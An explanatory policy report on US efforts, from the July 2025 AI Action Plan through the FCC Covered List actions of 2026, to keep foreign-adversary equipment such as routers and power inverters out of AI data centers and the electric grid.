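# Keeping foreign-adversary technology out of US AI infrastructure: the 2025 AI Action Plan and what followed

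## What the July 2025 plan asks for, and the security argument behind it

AI models run in data centers, which hold thousands of chips, servers and network switches and depend on outside power plants, transmission lines and telecommunications networks. Some of this equipment comes from China. The Trump administration wants to keep American AI infrastructure free of Chinese technology and of technology from any other foreign adversary, the term in US regulations for a government or person that officials have named as a long-term threat to national security. The administration set out this goal in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a strategy the White House released on July 23, 2025. A separate part of the plan covers export controls, which restrict the chips and chipmaking tools that may be sent to China.

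The passage is in the plan's infrastructure chapter, under a heading about faster permits for data centers. An opening paragraph sets a general rule against "any adversarial technology that could undermine U.S. AI dominance." The recommendation itself is one of seven bullets. Federal agencies should maintain "security guardrails" so that adversaries cannot insert "sensitive inputs" into the infrastructure. They should ensure that the domestic AI computing stack, meaning the layers from chips and servers up to the software that operates them, is "built on American products." They should also keep the energy and telecommunications systems that support it free of foreign-adversary information and communications technology and services (ICTS), "including software and relevant hardware."

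The bullet defines none of its terms. It also sets no date and names no agency to do the work, although many other recommendations in the plan begin by naming a lead department.

### What counts as an adversary's technology

The vocabulary comes from Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019 (Federal Register, 2019). Trump declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' use of weaknesses in information technology, and gave the Secretary of Commerce power to block the purchase, import, installation or use of information and communications technology and services (ICTS) in the United States. The order does not block any purchase, including of Chinese parts, until the Secretary makes two findings in consultation with other departments. The first is that someone under a foreign adversary's ownership, control, direction or jurisdiction designed, developed, manufactured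 or supplied the product. The second is that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security. The Secretary can act against a single transaction or write rules for a whole class of them, and can accept measures that reduce the risk instead of imposing a ban.

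The same order defines ICTS as any product or service "primarily intended" to carry out or enable the processing, storage, retrieval or communication of data by electronic means.

Commerce keeps its list of foreign adversaries in a regulation. As of August 7, 2026, *Determination of foreign adversaries* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, names China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The Maduro entry looks dated. *US Treasury drops Venezuela from countries facing outbound US investment restrictions* (Shalal, 2026) reported that the Treasury proposed in October 2026 to remove Venezuela from a separate list, which governs American investment abroad, because Maduro no longer held power. Commerce can amend its own list with immediate effect and without public comment.

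### Two standards, and three parts to test them on

The plan thus contains two standards. The computing stack should be American, while the energy and telecommunications systems around it need only be free of adversary ICTS, so they could use German or South Korean equipment.

A server that a Taiwanese company assembles in Taiwan for an American brand meets the no-adversary standard, provided that nothing inside it comes from a country on Commerce's list, because Taiwan is not on that list. The server may or may not be an "American product," a term the White House did not define. It qualifies if American design and branding are enough, but not if the product must be made on US soil. Requiring US manufacture would also exclude much of what data centers were buying in 2025; the White House wrote in the plan that America "must bring semiconductor manufacturing back."

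A Chinese-made power supply is an easy case only inside a server, where it is part of a computing stack that should be American. If a similar unit is installed in a substation, it is unclear whether it counts as ICTS. Its main job is to convert electricity, not process data. But the 2019 definition also covers hardware that *enables* data processing, and a unit built for servers has hardly any other use. A network port for remote monitoring would strengthen the case for treating the device as ICTS. Power inverters, which turn direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid, raise the same difficulty, and the plan's phrase "relevant hardware" does not resolve it.

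A device built in Ohio by an American company could pass as an American product and still fail the no-adversary standard if it runs Chinese firmware, the built-in software that controls a machine's hardware. Software counts as ICTS, and a developer in China is under Chinese jurisdiction. Read literally, the plan applies its ban on adversary software to energy and telecommunications, so only the vaguer sentence about guardrails would cover Chinese firmware in a server.

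A regulator who looks only at the place of assembly will therefore reject the Taiwanese server and admit the Chinese firmware. Checking who designed and controls each part will reverse both decisions, but the regulator has to trace the supply chain much further to do it.

### No legal force, and an order that left the condition out

The White House called the plan's contents "policy recommendations." In a client note, *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), the law firm Latham & Watkins described the plan as "not a formally binding document" and said it does not compel agencies or companies to act. The firm contrasted it with three executive orders that Trump signed the same day, which do bind federal agencies.

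One of them, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), deals with data-center construction. It has no rule on adversary technology, though it would have been the natural place for one. It does have a long definition of "Covered Components," the goods data centers depend on: transformers, switchgear, gas turbines, backup power, semiconductors, routers, storage hardware and data-management software. A ban on adversary parts would need nearly the same list, but the definition sets no condition on origin. A developer can qualify for the order's benefits by committing at least $500 million or adding more than 100 megawatts of electric load, without showing where the components came from. The benefits include loans, grants, tax incentives, quicker environmental review and access to federal land.

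The order tells agencies to identify existing financial support "consistent with the protection of national security." An official could perhaps rely on those words to refuse money to a project full of Chinese equipment, but nothing requires the official to do so. The order also opens federal support to factories that make covered components, which may in time put more American products on the market through subsidy rather than prohibition.

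In the same order, Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 2025, which had contained supply-chain terms. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), as Biden's order was titled, offered federal land for large AI data centers and attached conditions to the leases. Developers would have had to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, report their sources of capital, and limit the involvement of anyone whom the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Energy judged a security concern. They would also have had to buy an "appropriate share" of their most advanced chips from US factories as far as practicable, or draw up a plan to qualify such chips for use. Separately, Biden told the Defense Department to write rules within a year to protect computing hardware on its sites, and told the Commerce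 Department to report within 180 days on supply-chain risks to the data-center industry, including the electronics inside the buildings and the power equipment outside them.

The July order replaced none of this. Commerce's report was due about ten days before the revocation, and the Defense Department still had almost six months left for its rules. The loss was limited, because the lease conditions applied only to federal sites, the chip clause was easy to avoid, and none of these terms banned Chinese parts outright. Still, developers would have had to sign those terms, while the plan only makes a recommendation.

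### Espionage, sabotage and withheld supplies

The plan gives little reason for keeping these parts out beyond the phrase about undermining American dominance. The reasoning has to come from the 2019 order and from other passages of the plan, and it consists of three claims that can be true or false independently.

The espionage concern is that a component could let an adversary steal information. Trump cited "economic and industrial espionage" in the 2019 order. In an AI data center, the obvious target is a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine what the model can do. *Noteworthy* (2025) collects comments on the plan by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In it, Janet Egan argued that rising training costs and a growing American lead give hostile states more reason to steal such assets.

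A component could serve that purpose only if it met four conditions. It must sit where it can read valuable data or open a path to a machine that can. It must contain a hidden function or be able to receive one later through an update. It must be able to send data out without the operator noticing. Finally, the adversary's authorities must be able to compel or infiltrate the company that makes it. A network card or storage controller could meet the first condition, unlike a power transformer. An optical transceiver, which turns electrical signals into light for fiber links, also carries the traffic, though encrypted traffic is of little use to an eavesdropper.

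Where a part does handle readable data, exclusion is the right remedy, because inspectors cannot be confident of finding a hidden function in a modern chip, and an update can change firmware the day after they approve it. But exclusion does not stop a thief who bribes an employee or uses a stolen password, and Egan asked for cyber, physical and personnel security together.

Unlike data theft, sabotage doesn't require getting data out of the building. The attacker needs a way to trigger a failure, through a remote connection, an update or a preset timer, and the failure has to affect many devices. A single failed power supply disables one server at most, but ten thousand units of the same model shutting down on the same command could stop a site. The same event in grid equipment could black out customers with no connection to AI. The adversary must also be willing to expose its method and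 invite retaliation, so an attack is most likely during a war or a severe crisis.

Owners can reduce much of this risk through inspection and isolation. They can cut a device off from the internet, test each update before installing it, and buy backup units from a different manufacturer. Under the 2019 order, Commerce may accept such mitigation in place of a ban. But isolation can't stop code set to run on a timer, and manufacturers routinely service some equipment remotely, which requires a connection. Exclusion makes more sense for devices that an owner can neither isolate nor replace quickly. In either case, the assessment should focus on who controls the software, since a factory's location is a poor indicator of that.

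The concern about withholding applies even to products without defects. A Chinese transformer may work as promised, and Beijing could still stop the next shipment. The White House touched on this in the plan's semiconductor section, which presented American factories as protection against "disruption by foreign rivals." The threat is serious if the rival's companies hold a large share of world supply, if buyers have small stocks and no quick substitute, and if the rival's government will accept the lost sales. Equipment already in place would keep running, but a cutoff during a building boom would still do harm by disrupting repairs and new construction.

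The remedies for this danger are stockpiles and second suppliers. Biden's revoked order included similar measures. It told the Energy Department to publish forecasts of transformer supply and demand, and to consider buying transformers itself so that domestic manufacturers could invest with some certainty of sales. A ban on its own is a poor remedy if no other supplier is ready, because it would cause now the shortage that the adversary might have caused later.

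The security claims also support the plan's two standards to different degrees. Fear of spying and sabotage is a reason to refuse technology that an adversary controls, but not to refuse a clean server just because a Taiwanese company built it. Fear of withheld supplies gives some support to the demand for American products, because China could interrupt shipments from Taiwan without owning a factory there. Finding a backdoor in a Chinese device would therefore not justify an American-only computing stack. Nor would dependence on Chinese transformers show that any of them is dangerous to use.

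### First reactions

CSET, a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, described early reaction to the plan as "largely positive" but stressed that the plan contained only proposals. The item on adversary technology drew modest attention, and CSET's summary of the permitting section left it out.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, did discuss the passage. Its *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) counts the pairing of security with construction among the plan's most welcome features and approves of excluding foreign-adversary hardware and software. In its account of the passage, critical infrastructure rests on "trusted, American products." This conflates the two standards, because the White House asked for American products only in the computing stack. R Street also cautioned that implementation would be the hard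 part.

The comments from CNAS were more mixed. Emily Kilcrease, who directs its program on energy, economics and security, pointed to a conflict between bringing manufacturing home and building quickly, and warned that tariffs could cancel out the gains from faster permits. Her warning was about tariffs, but a ban makes the conflict worse, because buyers can still get tariffed goods by paying more. Egan thought that companies lack the intelligence they need to defend themselves against capable states. She wanted government help to reach data-center operators as well as AI laboratories, and accepted that mandatory requirements might eventually be necessary. Geoff Gertz noted that Commerce had held the power to block adversary ICTS since 2019, and took the passage as a sign that a "long-awaited rulemaking" for data centers might be coming soon.

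## How the work moved from the Commerce Department to the FCC

Commerce prepared the data-center rulemaking that Gertz expected. Its spring 2025 regulatory agenda listed "Networking Equipment and Services in Data Centers" as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before taking public comments. The rule would have been based on the 2019 executive order. The law firm Morgan Lewis described the rulemaking as unfinished in *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026).

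On February 12, 2026, Reuters reported that the administration had shelved restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for US data centers ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping planned for April. The administration had also put on hold a ban on China Telecom's US operations and a proposed ban on routers from TP-Link, a California company spun off from a Chinese one. These decisions followed an October 2025 trade truce in which China agreed to delay export restrictions on the rare-earth minerals that electronics makers need. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* carries the full Reuters story, and Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) summarized it the same day.

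The story relies on unnamed people, but they described events inside the department in some detail. Commerce Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler held back the measures for much of 2025, saying he needed agreement from the White House and the Commerce Secretary. After the truce, leaders told the office that polices foreign technology to "focus on Iran and Russia," and in January 2026 the department removed the office's head. One source thought her successor might revive some of the measures if relations with China worsened. Commerce told Reuters that it was actively using its powers against foreign technology risks and would continue to do so.

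Wendy Cutler, a former US trade official, said China's willingness to cut off rare earths "ties the president's hands." If she is right, China's control of rare earths helped Chinese companies keep selling technology to the United States. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, found it ironic that Washington was trying to escape China's leverage over rare earths while letting it gain new leverage in data centers.

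The same Commerce office had been preparing rules on drones and on routers for homes and small offices. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, restricted both products instead.

### How a radio regulator controls electronics

Fast-switching circuits give off radio waves that can disturb other equipment, even in a product with no antenna. To prevent this interference, the FCC requires most electronic devices to have an approval, called an equipment authorization, before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tip of the Spear*, a client note from the law firm Holland & Knight, that the requirement extends to products with digital circuitry or power supplies. The FCC can therefore keep a large share of the world's electronics out of the country by refusing authorization.

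Congress passed two laws that made national security a condition of FCC equipment authorization. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 required the FCC to publish a Covered List of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 required it to refuse new authorizations for equipment on the list.

The FCC can add entries only after a national security determination from Congress, a national security agency, an expert interagency body, or Commerce acting under the 2019 order. Commerce could therefore have sent the FCC a finding on data-center equipment, just as it sent one on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024. The White House has instead convened an interagency panel for the entries since December 2025.

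The router entry followed the usual process. The panel issued its determination on Friday, March 20, 2026, and the FCC's public safety bureau listed the routers on Monday, without public comment. The FCC (2026) treated the listing as "required" by law once it received the determination. From that day, new models of foreign-produced consumer routers needed an exemption to get an authorization.

"Production" here includes manufacturing, assembly, design and development. A router designed in California and assembled in Vietnam is foreign-produced, and one assembled in Ohio from a Chinese design seems to be as well.

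Retailers could continue to import and sell models that already had an authorization, and households could keep using them. But the exemption for existing models nearly freezes their design. Under FCC rules from October 2025, a manufacturer cannot modify an approved model if the change would turn it into covered equipment. That would have blocked even security updates for foreign-made routers and drones, so the FCC waived the rule for software and firmware, at first for a limited period and now until 2029. From May 2026, it also gave AT&T, the router manufacturer Sercomm and others one-year waivers for limited hardware changes because parts were scarce. A similar freeze on data-center networking equipment would cause problems sooner, since operators want new generations of hardware for each round of construction.

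A manufacturer can avoid the listing by obtaining conditional approval from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) or the Department of Homeland Security. According to Morgan Lewis, the applicant must disclose its ownership, its components and their countries of origin, and the source of its software, and must submit a plan with dates for moving production to the United States. An approval lasts up to 18 months. Netgear and Adtran received theirs on April 14, about three weeks after the listing, and Amazon and its eero brand received theirs on April 22.

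### The June 2026 ban on older models

The FCC can stop the import and marketing of models it has already authorized. In October 2025, it adopted a procedure for doing this, with at least 30 days of public comment. On June 26, 2026, it used the procedure against equipment it had listed by 2024 and authorized before its November 2022 rules. The ban took effect on July 16, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban Expanded by FCC* notes.

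The order chiefly affects five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera. It applies to equipment from the last three only when the equipment is used for certain purposes, such as public safety or the security of government facilities. Surveillance of critical infrastructure is another such purpose, but a court had rejected the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure" as too broad, so the FCC postponed that part of the order until it had a lawful definition. It adopted a new one in July. Owners may keep using equipment they already have.

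Small installers told the FCC that they would be left with unsold Hikvision stock, in one case worth $500,000. Others wanted a phased transition or an exemption for spare parts. The FCC refused, arguing that a delay would encourage importers to flood the market and that allowing replacement parts would defeat the purpose of the ban. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, supported the order, noting that only a handful of companies made the equipment and that buyers already had alternatives. Hikvision disputes the FCC's authority to restrict models the agency has already approved. Its challenge to the October 2025 procedure was still before a federal appeals court when the FCC issued the June order.

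### From named companies to whole categories

Until December 2025, nearly every entry on the FCC's list named a company. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order adopted in July, describes that December's drone entry as the first to depend on where production takes place. According to Wallsten's *The FCC Got the Router Ban Wrong. It Knew Better* (2026), Congress had passed a defense law giving security agencies a year to review drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI, which would be listed automatically if the agencies failed to finish. The White House panel instead issued a determination against all foreign-made drones and their critical components.

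In January 2026 the FCC temporarily exempted drones on a military-approved list and components that met the Buy American standard for domestic products, and in June it exempted toy drones. Arnold & Porter's *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that the FCC added the July entries one day after the determinations they were based on. Like the router entry, they apply only to new models, according to White & Case's *US Federal Communications Commission prohibits new foreign-made power inverters and mobile robots*.

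| FCC action | What it restricts | Test | Connection to AI infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 22, 2025 | New drones and critical drone components | Mainly place of production | None to speak of; sets the precedent |
| March 23, 2026 | New consumer routers | Place of production | Slight; leaves out business-grade routers |
| June 26, 2026 | Import and marketing of older equipment listed by 2024 | Named companies | Direct for telecommunications networks |
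| July 28, 2026 | New connected power inverters | Place of production | Direct, through solar plants, batteries and backup power |
| July 28, 2026 | New advanced robotic devices | Place of production | Indirect, through factories, logistics and site security |

Baker McKenzie's client note on the July entries lists data centers among the places that use connected inverters. Robots matter less to a data center than inverters do, but they matter to the factories that supply it. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that the FCC gave Intel a waiver for foreign-made factory robots. Without the waiver, a measure meant to bring production to the United States could have hampered an American chipmaker.

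The categories do not match the two standards in the AI Action Plan, because the administration applied the stricter standard to power equipment but not to servers and data-center switches. A new inverter made in Germany would meet the plan's no-adversary standard for energy systems, but it needed a conditional approval under the July entry. Servers and switches are supposed to be American under the plan, but at the end of July 2026 they faced no test of where they were made.

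### Procedure and court review

Scott Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the router entry with the FCC's action against Huawei and ZTE. After listing those companies in March 2021, the FCC opened a public rulemaking that lasted until November 2022. Commenters persuaded it to treat Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera less severely than Huawei and ZTE, and to define more clearly which equipment was covered. The FCC also answered constitutional objections on the record, which Wallsten thinks made the rules easier to defend in court. The router entry had no comment period and no published estimate of costs or benefits.

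The comparison is a little unfair to the FCC. As Wallsten concedes, the FCC also listed Huawei quickly, and the law may leave it little discretion once it receives a determination. The long proceeding concerned the general rules for refusing authorizations, which now apply automatically to each new entry on the list. But when the FCC adopted those rules in 2022, they applied to a few named companies. Applying them to every foreign manufacturer of a product raises questions about scope and transition that the FCC had no reason to settle in the earlier proceeding. Wallsten argues that it was free to seek comment on them.

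His criticism of the evidence is harder to answer. The White House panel cited Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking campaigns, as reasons to exclude foreign routers. Volt Typhoon mainly broke into Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. Salt Typhoon entered American telecommunications companies through Cisco equipment, in most cases with stolen passwords, according to Cisco's researchers. Moving the factory to Texas would not address either weakness, but longer software support and better password security would.

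The panel's second argument was that the United States "can no longer depend on foreign nations for router manufacturing." That supports a rule against all foreign production only if depending on Taiwan or Finland is also dangerous, and Chinese hacking is not evidence that it is.

Wallsten calls the conditional approvals industrial policy rather than a security check because of the demand for onshoring plans. Goel and colleagues, who advise companies on these rules rather than campaign against them, also describe the FCC's new role as "security-driven industrial policy." In *The FCC Covered List*, published in October by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Badgi (2026) likewise treats the change from high-risk suppliers to entire product categories as a matter of economic policy as well as national security.

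Anyone who wants a court to examine an entry may have to wait. The FCC issues entries through its public safety bureau, and it has argued in litigation that an objector must first ask the full commission to review the bureau's decision. The commission generally will not hear arguments that the objector did not first make to the bureau. Goel and colleagues list this resistance to challenge among the method's attractions for officials. A manufacturer can lose months of sales before a judge considers the evidence. DJI sued over the drone entry in February 2026, and a month later the FCC was still receiving comments on petitions to reconsider it. One comment, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Protecting against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), opposed the petitions, citing the dangers of DJI and Autel, another Chinese drone company.

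The speed has a practical justification, because if the FCC announced an entry months ahead, manufacturers could rush their next models through authorization and then sell them for years. Wallsten replies that hackers exploited routers already in American homes, which the entry doesn't remove, so urgency is a weak excuse for skipping public comment. The risk of a rush does justify an immediate pause on new authorizations, but the FCC could have taken comments during the pause.

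The shift has also left Commerce's technology office with an uncertain role. In *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, published by the legal news service Law360, Jeydel writes that the FCC's actions raise serious questions about the office's purpose and future. The office still regulates Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles, which the FCC's robot entry leaves to it. Commerce can also forbid a data center operator to install or use a product. An FCC entry stops new models from reaching the market, but an operator with Chinese switches already in its racks may keep running them.

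### Allied producers and the cost

An entry based on place of production applies equally to a Chinese state company and to a trusted manufacturer in Japan, Taiwan or Mexico. The Disruptive Competition Project's *A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (2026) makes this its main objection and warns that the rules could cut off hardware that American AI companies need. The project belongs to the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for communications and technology companies, many of which have money at stake because they buy or sell foreign-made equipment.

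The association has put numbers on the objection. CCIA's *The Supply Chain Costs of the FCC's 2026 Covered List Regime* (2026), by its chief economist Trevor Wagener, contains several estimates of different scope:

- $4.4 billion over five years for the rules that require domestic production of drones, routers, inverters and robots.
- $5.3 billion over five years for all of the FCC's 2026 Covered List actions.
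- About $7.7 billion in total if the FCC also adopts the rules it proposed in July. These could require lists of the hardware and software in each device, and formal certification even for American-made products in the listed categories.

The $4.4 billion figure is narrower and should not be added to the others. The FCC's estimate is $489 million, but it covers only the rules adopted on July 22, before the inverter and robot entries. CCIA is therefore right that the government has published no cost estimate for the category bans, though the gap between $489 million and $7.7 billion exists mostly because the two sides counted different things.

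Wagener also calculates that limiting the ban to production in adversary countries would save $4.3 billion of the $4.4 billion cost. In his model, almost the entire cost therefore comes from excluding friendly countries, and excluding China costs almost nothing. This can hold only if buyers can replace Chinese products cheaply with allied ones, which is plausible where Taiwanese or European manufacturers have spare capacity but much less so where China dominates production. CCIA's press release and summary give the totals without the assumptions behind them, so the figures are better evidence of where the cost comes from than of its size. They also cover the whole economy, so they don't measure the cost of securing data centers.

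Conditional approvals reduce the effect on allies. Wallsten complained on March 27 that the FCC treated a Netgear router assembled in Vietnam like a Chinese-designed one from TP-Link, and Netgear had its conditional approval 18 days later. But a trusted company must still apply, promise American production and risk not having its approval renewed, none of which a list of adversaries would have required.

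FCC Chairman Brendan Carr, by contrast, said on September 30 that the Covered List process was "working exceptionally well" (Neenan, 2026, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*). The best argument for broad listings is that a Chinese company listed by name can still sell its goods under another brand or supply a nearly finished product to another company. The FCC has investigated sales of relabeled equipment, and in October 2025 it clarified the meaning of "produced by" to stop companies from evading the list through rebranding. Under a test based on place of production, officials don't have to prove who is behind a brand.

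A ban on production in China alone would block relabeled goods from Chinese factories as effectively as the worldwide ban does. The worldwide ban also blocks what Chinese companies make in places like Vietnam, and everything their Japanese and American competitors make there. Officials could use Commerce's test of ownership, control and jurisdiction to tell these manufacturers apart, but they would have to investigate each one. The administration has chosen to exclude them all first and let the trusted ones apply to be readmitted.

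Some supporters of the Covered List think even this leaves too much in place. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, told the FCC in August that thousands of authorized devices containing parts from listed companies remain in use. A ban on new models, however broad, does not remove them. The foundation wants the FCC to examine the components inside devices (FDD 2026).

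## Power equipment: the inverter restrictions of July 2026 and their narrowing

A large data center takes electricity from the grid at high voltage, and transformers reduce the voltage in stages before the current reaches the servers. Since even a brief interruption would crash the servers, operators install an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). In most designs, a rectifier turns alternating current from the grid into direct current to charge batteries, and an inverter turns the batteries' output back into alternating current. The batteries supply power for a few minutes while backup generators start.

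Solar farms and grid batteries need inverters too, and most modern wind turbines deliver their power through similar converters. Solar, wind and batteries make up the vast majority of new US generating capacity, according to Canary Media's *Trump admin bans 'new' foreign-made inverters. What does that mean?*

An inverter runs software that controls how much power it delivers and when it disconnects from the grid, and manufacturers build in remote access for updates and maintenance. Grid batteries have inverters plus electronics that monitor the cells, often over a network. A transformer is mostly copper and steel and has no computer to hack, although utilities attach networked sensors and controls to some. The larger worry with transformers is that a supplier might withhold them.

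### What an attacker could do

A grid's supply has to match its demand from second to second. Operators keep reserves to cover the sudden loss of their largest power plants, but someone who controlled inverters at many sites could shut off more power than those reserves can replace. If thirty solar farms of 100 megawatts each stopped at once, the grid would lose 3,000 megawatts, about as much as three large nuclear reactors produce. Automatic equipment would cut off customers to restore the balance. If it cut too little or too late, more power plants would disconnect to avoid damage and the blackout would spread. An attacker could also leave the inverters running but change their settings so that they shut down during minor disturbances that would not normally stop them.

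An attacker needs a route to thousands of devices, and the obvious one is the manufacturer's maintenance service. According to a Reuters report carried by The Japan Times, utilities typically install firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China. These firewalls work only if all of the inverters' traffic passes through them.

A well-equipped data center would keep running through a blackout until its generators ran out of fuel, so most of the harm would fall on other customers. A compromised UPS could shut down a single data center even while the grid was working normally.

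### The 2025 reports and the laboratory tests

In that May 2025 report, two anonymous people told Reuters that some Chinese-made inverters contained unexplained communication equipment. One of them said that undocumented devices, including cellular radios, had also turned up in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. A cellular radio could bypass a utility's firewall. *Distrust Grows*, from the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group that campaigns for domestic manufacturing, quotes one source describing "a built-in way to physically destroy the grid." Reuters could not find out how many devices the officials had looked at. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo."

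The Energy Department's national laboratories later inspected about 30 inverters and found "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless functions, according to pv magazine India's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). In two cases the communications differed from the official documentation. The department judged these differences unintentional and harmless, saying that such documents often list only the communication functions that are switched on. It gave its report to some energy companies but did not publish it, Reuters wrote in February 2026.

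The tests are good evidence that hidden radios are uncommon in Chinese inverters, but weak evidence that there are none. If one inverter in ten contained a radio, a random sample of 30 would miss them all only about 4 percent of the time. If one in fifty did, the sample would miss them all more than half the time. The press accounts describe tests only on inverters, so the claim about batteries remains unresolved.

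An attacker may not need a hidden radio, because a manufacturer that services its inverters over the internet already has a connection it could misuse. Chinese authorities could order a Chinese company to do so, and inspecting the hardware cannot rule out such misuse.

### The July entry

Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) wrote to the Commerce Department in December 2025, urging it to protect the grid from Chinese-made solar and battery inverters. The FCC acted instead, on July 28, 2026, after a determination from the White House panel. Reuters had reported a draft ban on Chinese inverters earlier that month, but the final version covered inverters from every foreign country.

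The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) gives the panel's two reasons: dependence on foreign supply could disrupt the US economy, and connected inverters endanger critical infrastructure. The panel warned that foreign companies could "turn off the inverters" or use them to collect data. The passages the FCC quoted describe ordinary remote access and do not mention hidden devices. Some supporters did mention them, including the America First Policy Institute. It cited the undocumented devices in the FCC's collection of endorsements, *What They Are Saying* (2026), about six months after the Energy Department's tests became public.

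The law firm Stoel Rives' *It Happened* (2026) sets out the panel's definitions. A covered inverter converts direct current to alternating current or the reverse, and contains components for remote communication or control "through Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth, or other similar connections." It counts as foreign-produced unless it meets the Buy American standard, which requires that it is built in the United States and that domestic components account for more than 65 percent of component costs. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029. The standard applies to American and foreign companies alike, so an inverter that an American company builds abroad counts as foreign-produced.

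Like the router entry, the inverter entry blocks only new models. The FCC (2026) said in a fact sheet that the entry does not affect sales to federal agencies. Stoel Rives explained that the FCC's rules don't govern grid connection, correcting reports that solar projects with foreign inverters could no longer legally connect.

A manufacturer seeking conditional approval must apply by January 1, 2028. As with routers, it must disclose its supply chain and commit to American production. But Stoel Rives found no requirement for a code audit, and no way for a company to qualify by showing that outsiders cannot manipulate its device. A German manufacturer with excellent security but no plans for an American factory would have little prospect of approval.

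### The August revision

On August 20, the FCC (2026) rewrote the entry after a new determination from the Department of War. In *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*, Casper (2026) called the result a significant retreat, although one change made the entry stricter.

The stricter change was to cover wired connections explicitly. Large solar farms often link their inverters by Ethernet or fiber, and Stoel Rives had argued in July that the original wording might cover only wireless connections. The department wrote that it had always meant to include wired ones. It also added inverters designed to accept a communication component. The law firm Steptoe's *FCC Substantially Revises Covered List Restrictions on Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* points out that a manufacturer may therefore gain nothing by selling that part separately.

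The department also narrowed the entry to inverters that run in parallel with the grid and sometimes deliver power to it. It exempted inverters eligible for the section 45X tax credit, which rewards companies for making certain energy components in the United States. The table shows how both versions apply to four examples.

| Inverter | From July 28 | From August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| New German model for solar farms, connected only by Ethernet | Unclear | Needs conditional approval |
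| New Taiwanese UPS with Wi-Fi that powers only its own building | Needs conditional approval | Apparently allowed |
| New grid model assembled in Texas, mostly from imported parts, and eligible for section 45X | Needs conditional approval | Allowed |
| Chinese solar-farm model authorized before July 28 | Allowed | Allowed |

The department's security reason for releasing inverters that cannot feed the grid from the restrictions was that if one fails, the damage is local and the owner can generally manage it. That makes sense for the grid as a whole, but the AI Action Plan aims to protect AI infrastructure, where a local failure could shut down one of the country's largest computing sites. After the revision, the FCC's entry no longer seems to cover the inverters inside a typical data center's UPS.

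### Does a tax credit show that a device is secure?

The Department of War based the section 45X exemption on the 2025 tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. That law denies the 45X credit to components that contain "material assistance from a prohibited foreign entity," a category that includes companies under Chinese control. The department reasoned that Congress and President Trump had therefore decided to treat eligible inverters as domestic products, and so concluded that these inverters "do not pose the unacceptable security risks" found in July.

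On the panel's first concern, dependence on foreign supply, the exemption is reasonable. A company must make the component in the United States to claim the credit, and the limit on Chinese assistance reduces Beijing's ability to stop production. The limit also makes it less likely that a Chinese company is behind the product.

It does much less for the panel's second concern, cybersecurity. The tax law measures Chinese assistance mainly by its share of material costs and permits some of it. A communication module worth a few dollars barely affects that share, though an attacker would probably start there. Tax officials also don't test whether a stranger can send the inverter a command or replace its firmware. An inverter assembled in Texas could qualify even if its update system were poorly protected, while a better-protected German model would still need a conditional approval.

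The July entry had the same weakness, because a device was exempt from it if it met the Buy American cost threshold. In August the department added a second manufacturing test but still did not require any check of cybersecurity. It could have required exempt manufacturers to show who controls their update servers, or to let utilities disable remote access.

Around the time of the revision, FCC Commissioner Anna Gomez said American companies were worried about the "haphazard and chaotic way" the agency was rolling out changes to the Covered List, Casper reported. She was not addressing the tax-credit exemption. She supports protecting communications networks from foreign adversaries but wants clearer rules. The inverter entry is a fair example of what she was criticizing, since the FCC replaced the entry's central definition after 23 days.

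### Tax credits and the August 26 order

Under the 2025 tax law, developers of solar farms and grid batteries can also lose their tax credits if too much of the equipment's cost goes to companies under Chinese control. They may still buy the equipment, but losing the credits raises its effective price. Unlike the FCC's entry, these limits cover the batteries themselves as well as inverters, and treat German or South Korean suppliers differently from Chinese ones.

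On August 26, Trump addressed the rest of the grid in an executive order, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), which cites data centers and AI as reasons for the country's growing dependence on electricity. The order covers transformers, grid batteries, inverters, generators, industrial control systems and UPS equipment that supports critical infrastructure, but its definition refers to items used in the high-voltage grid's substations, control rooms and generating stations. A data center with its own substation might be partly covered, but a UPS beside the server hall probably would not be.

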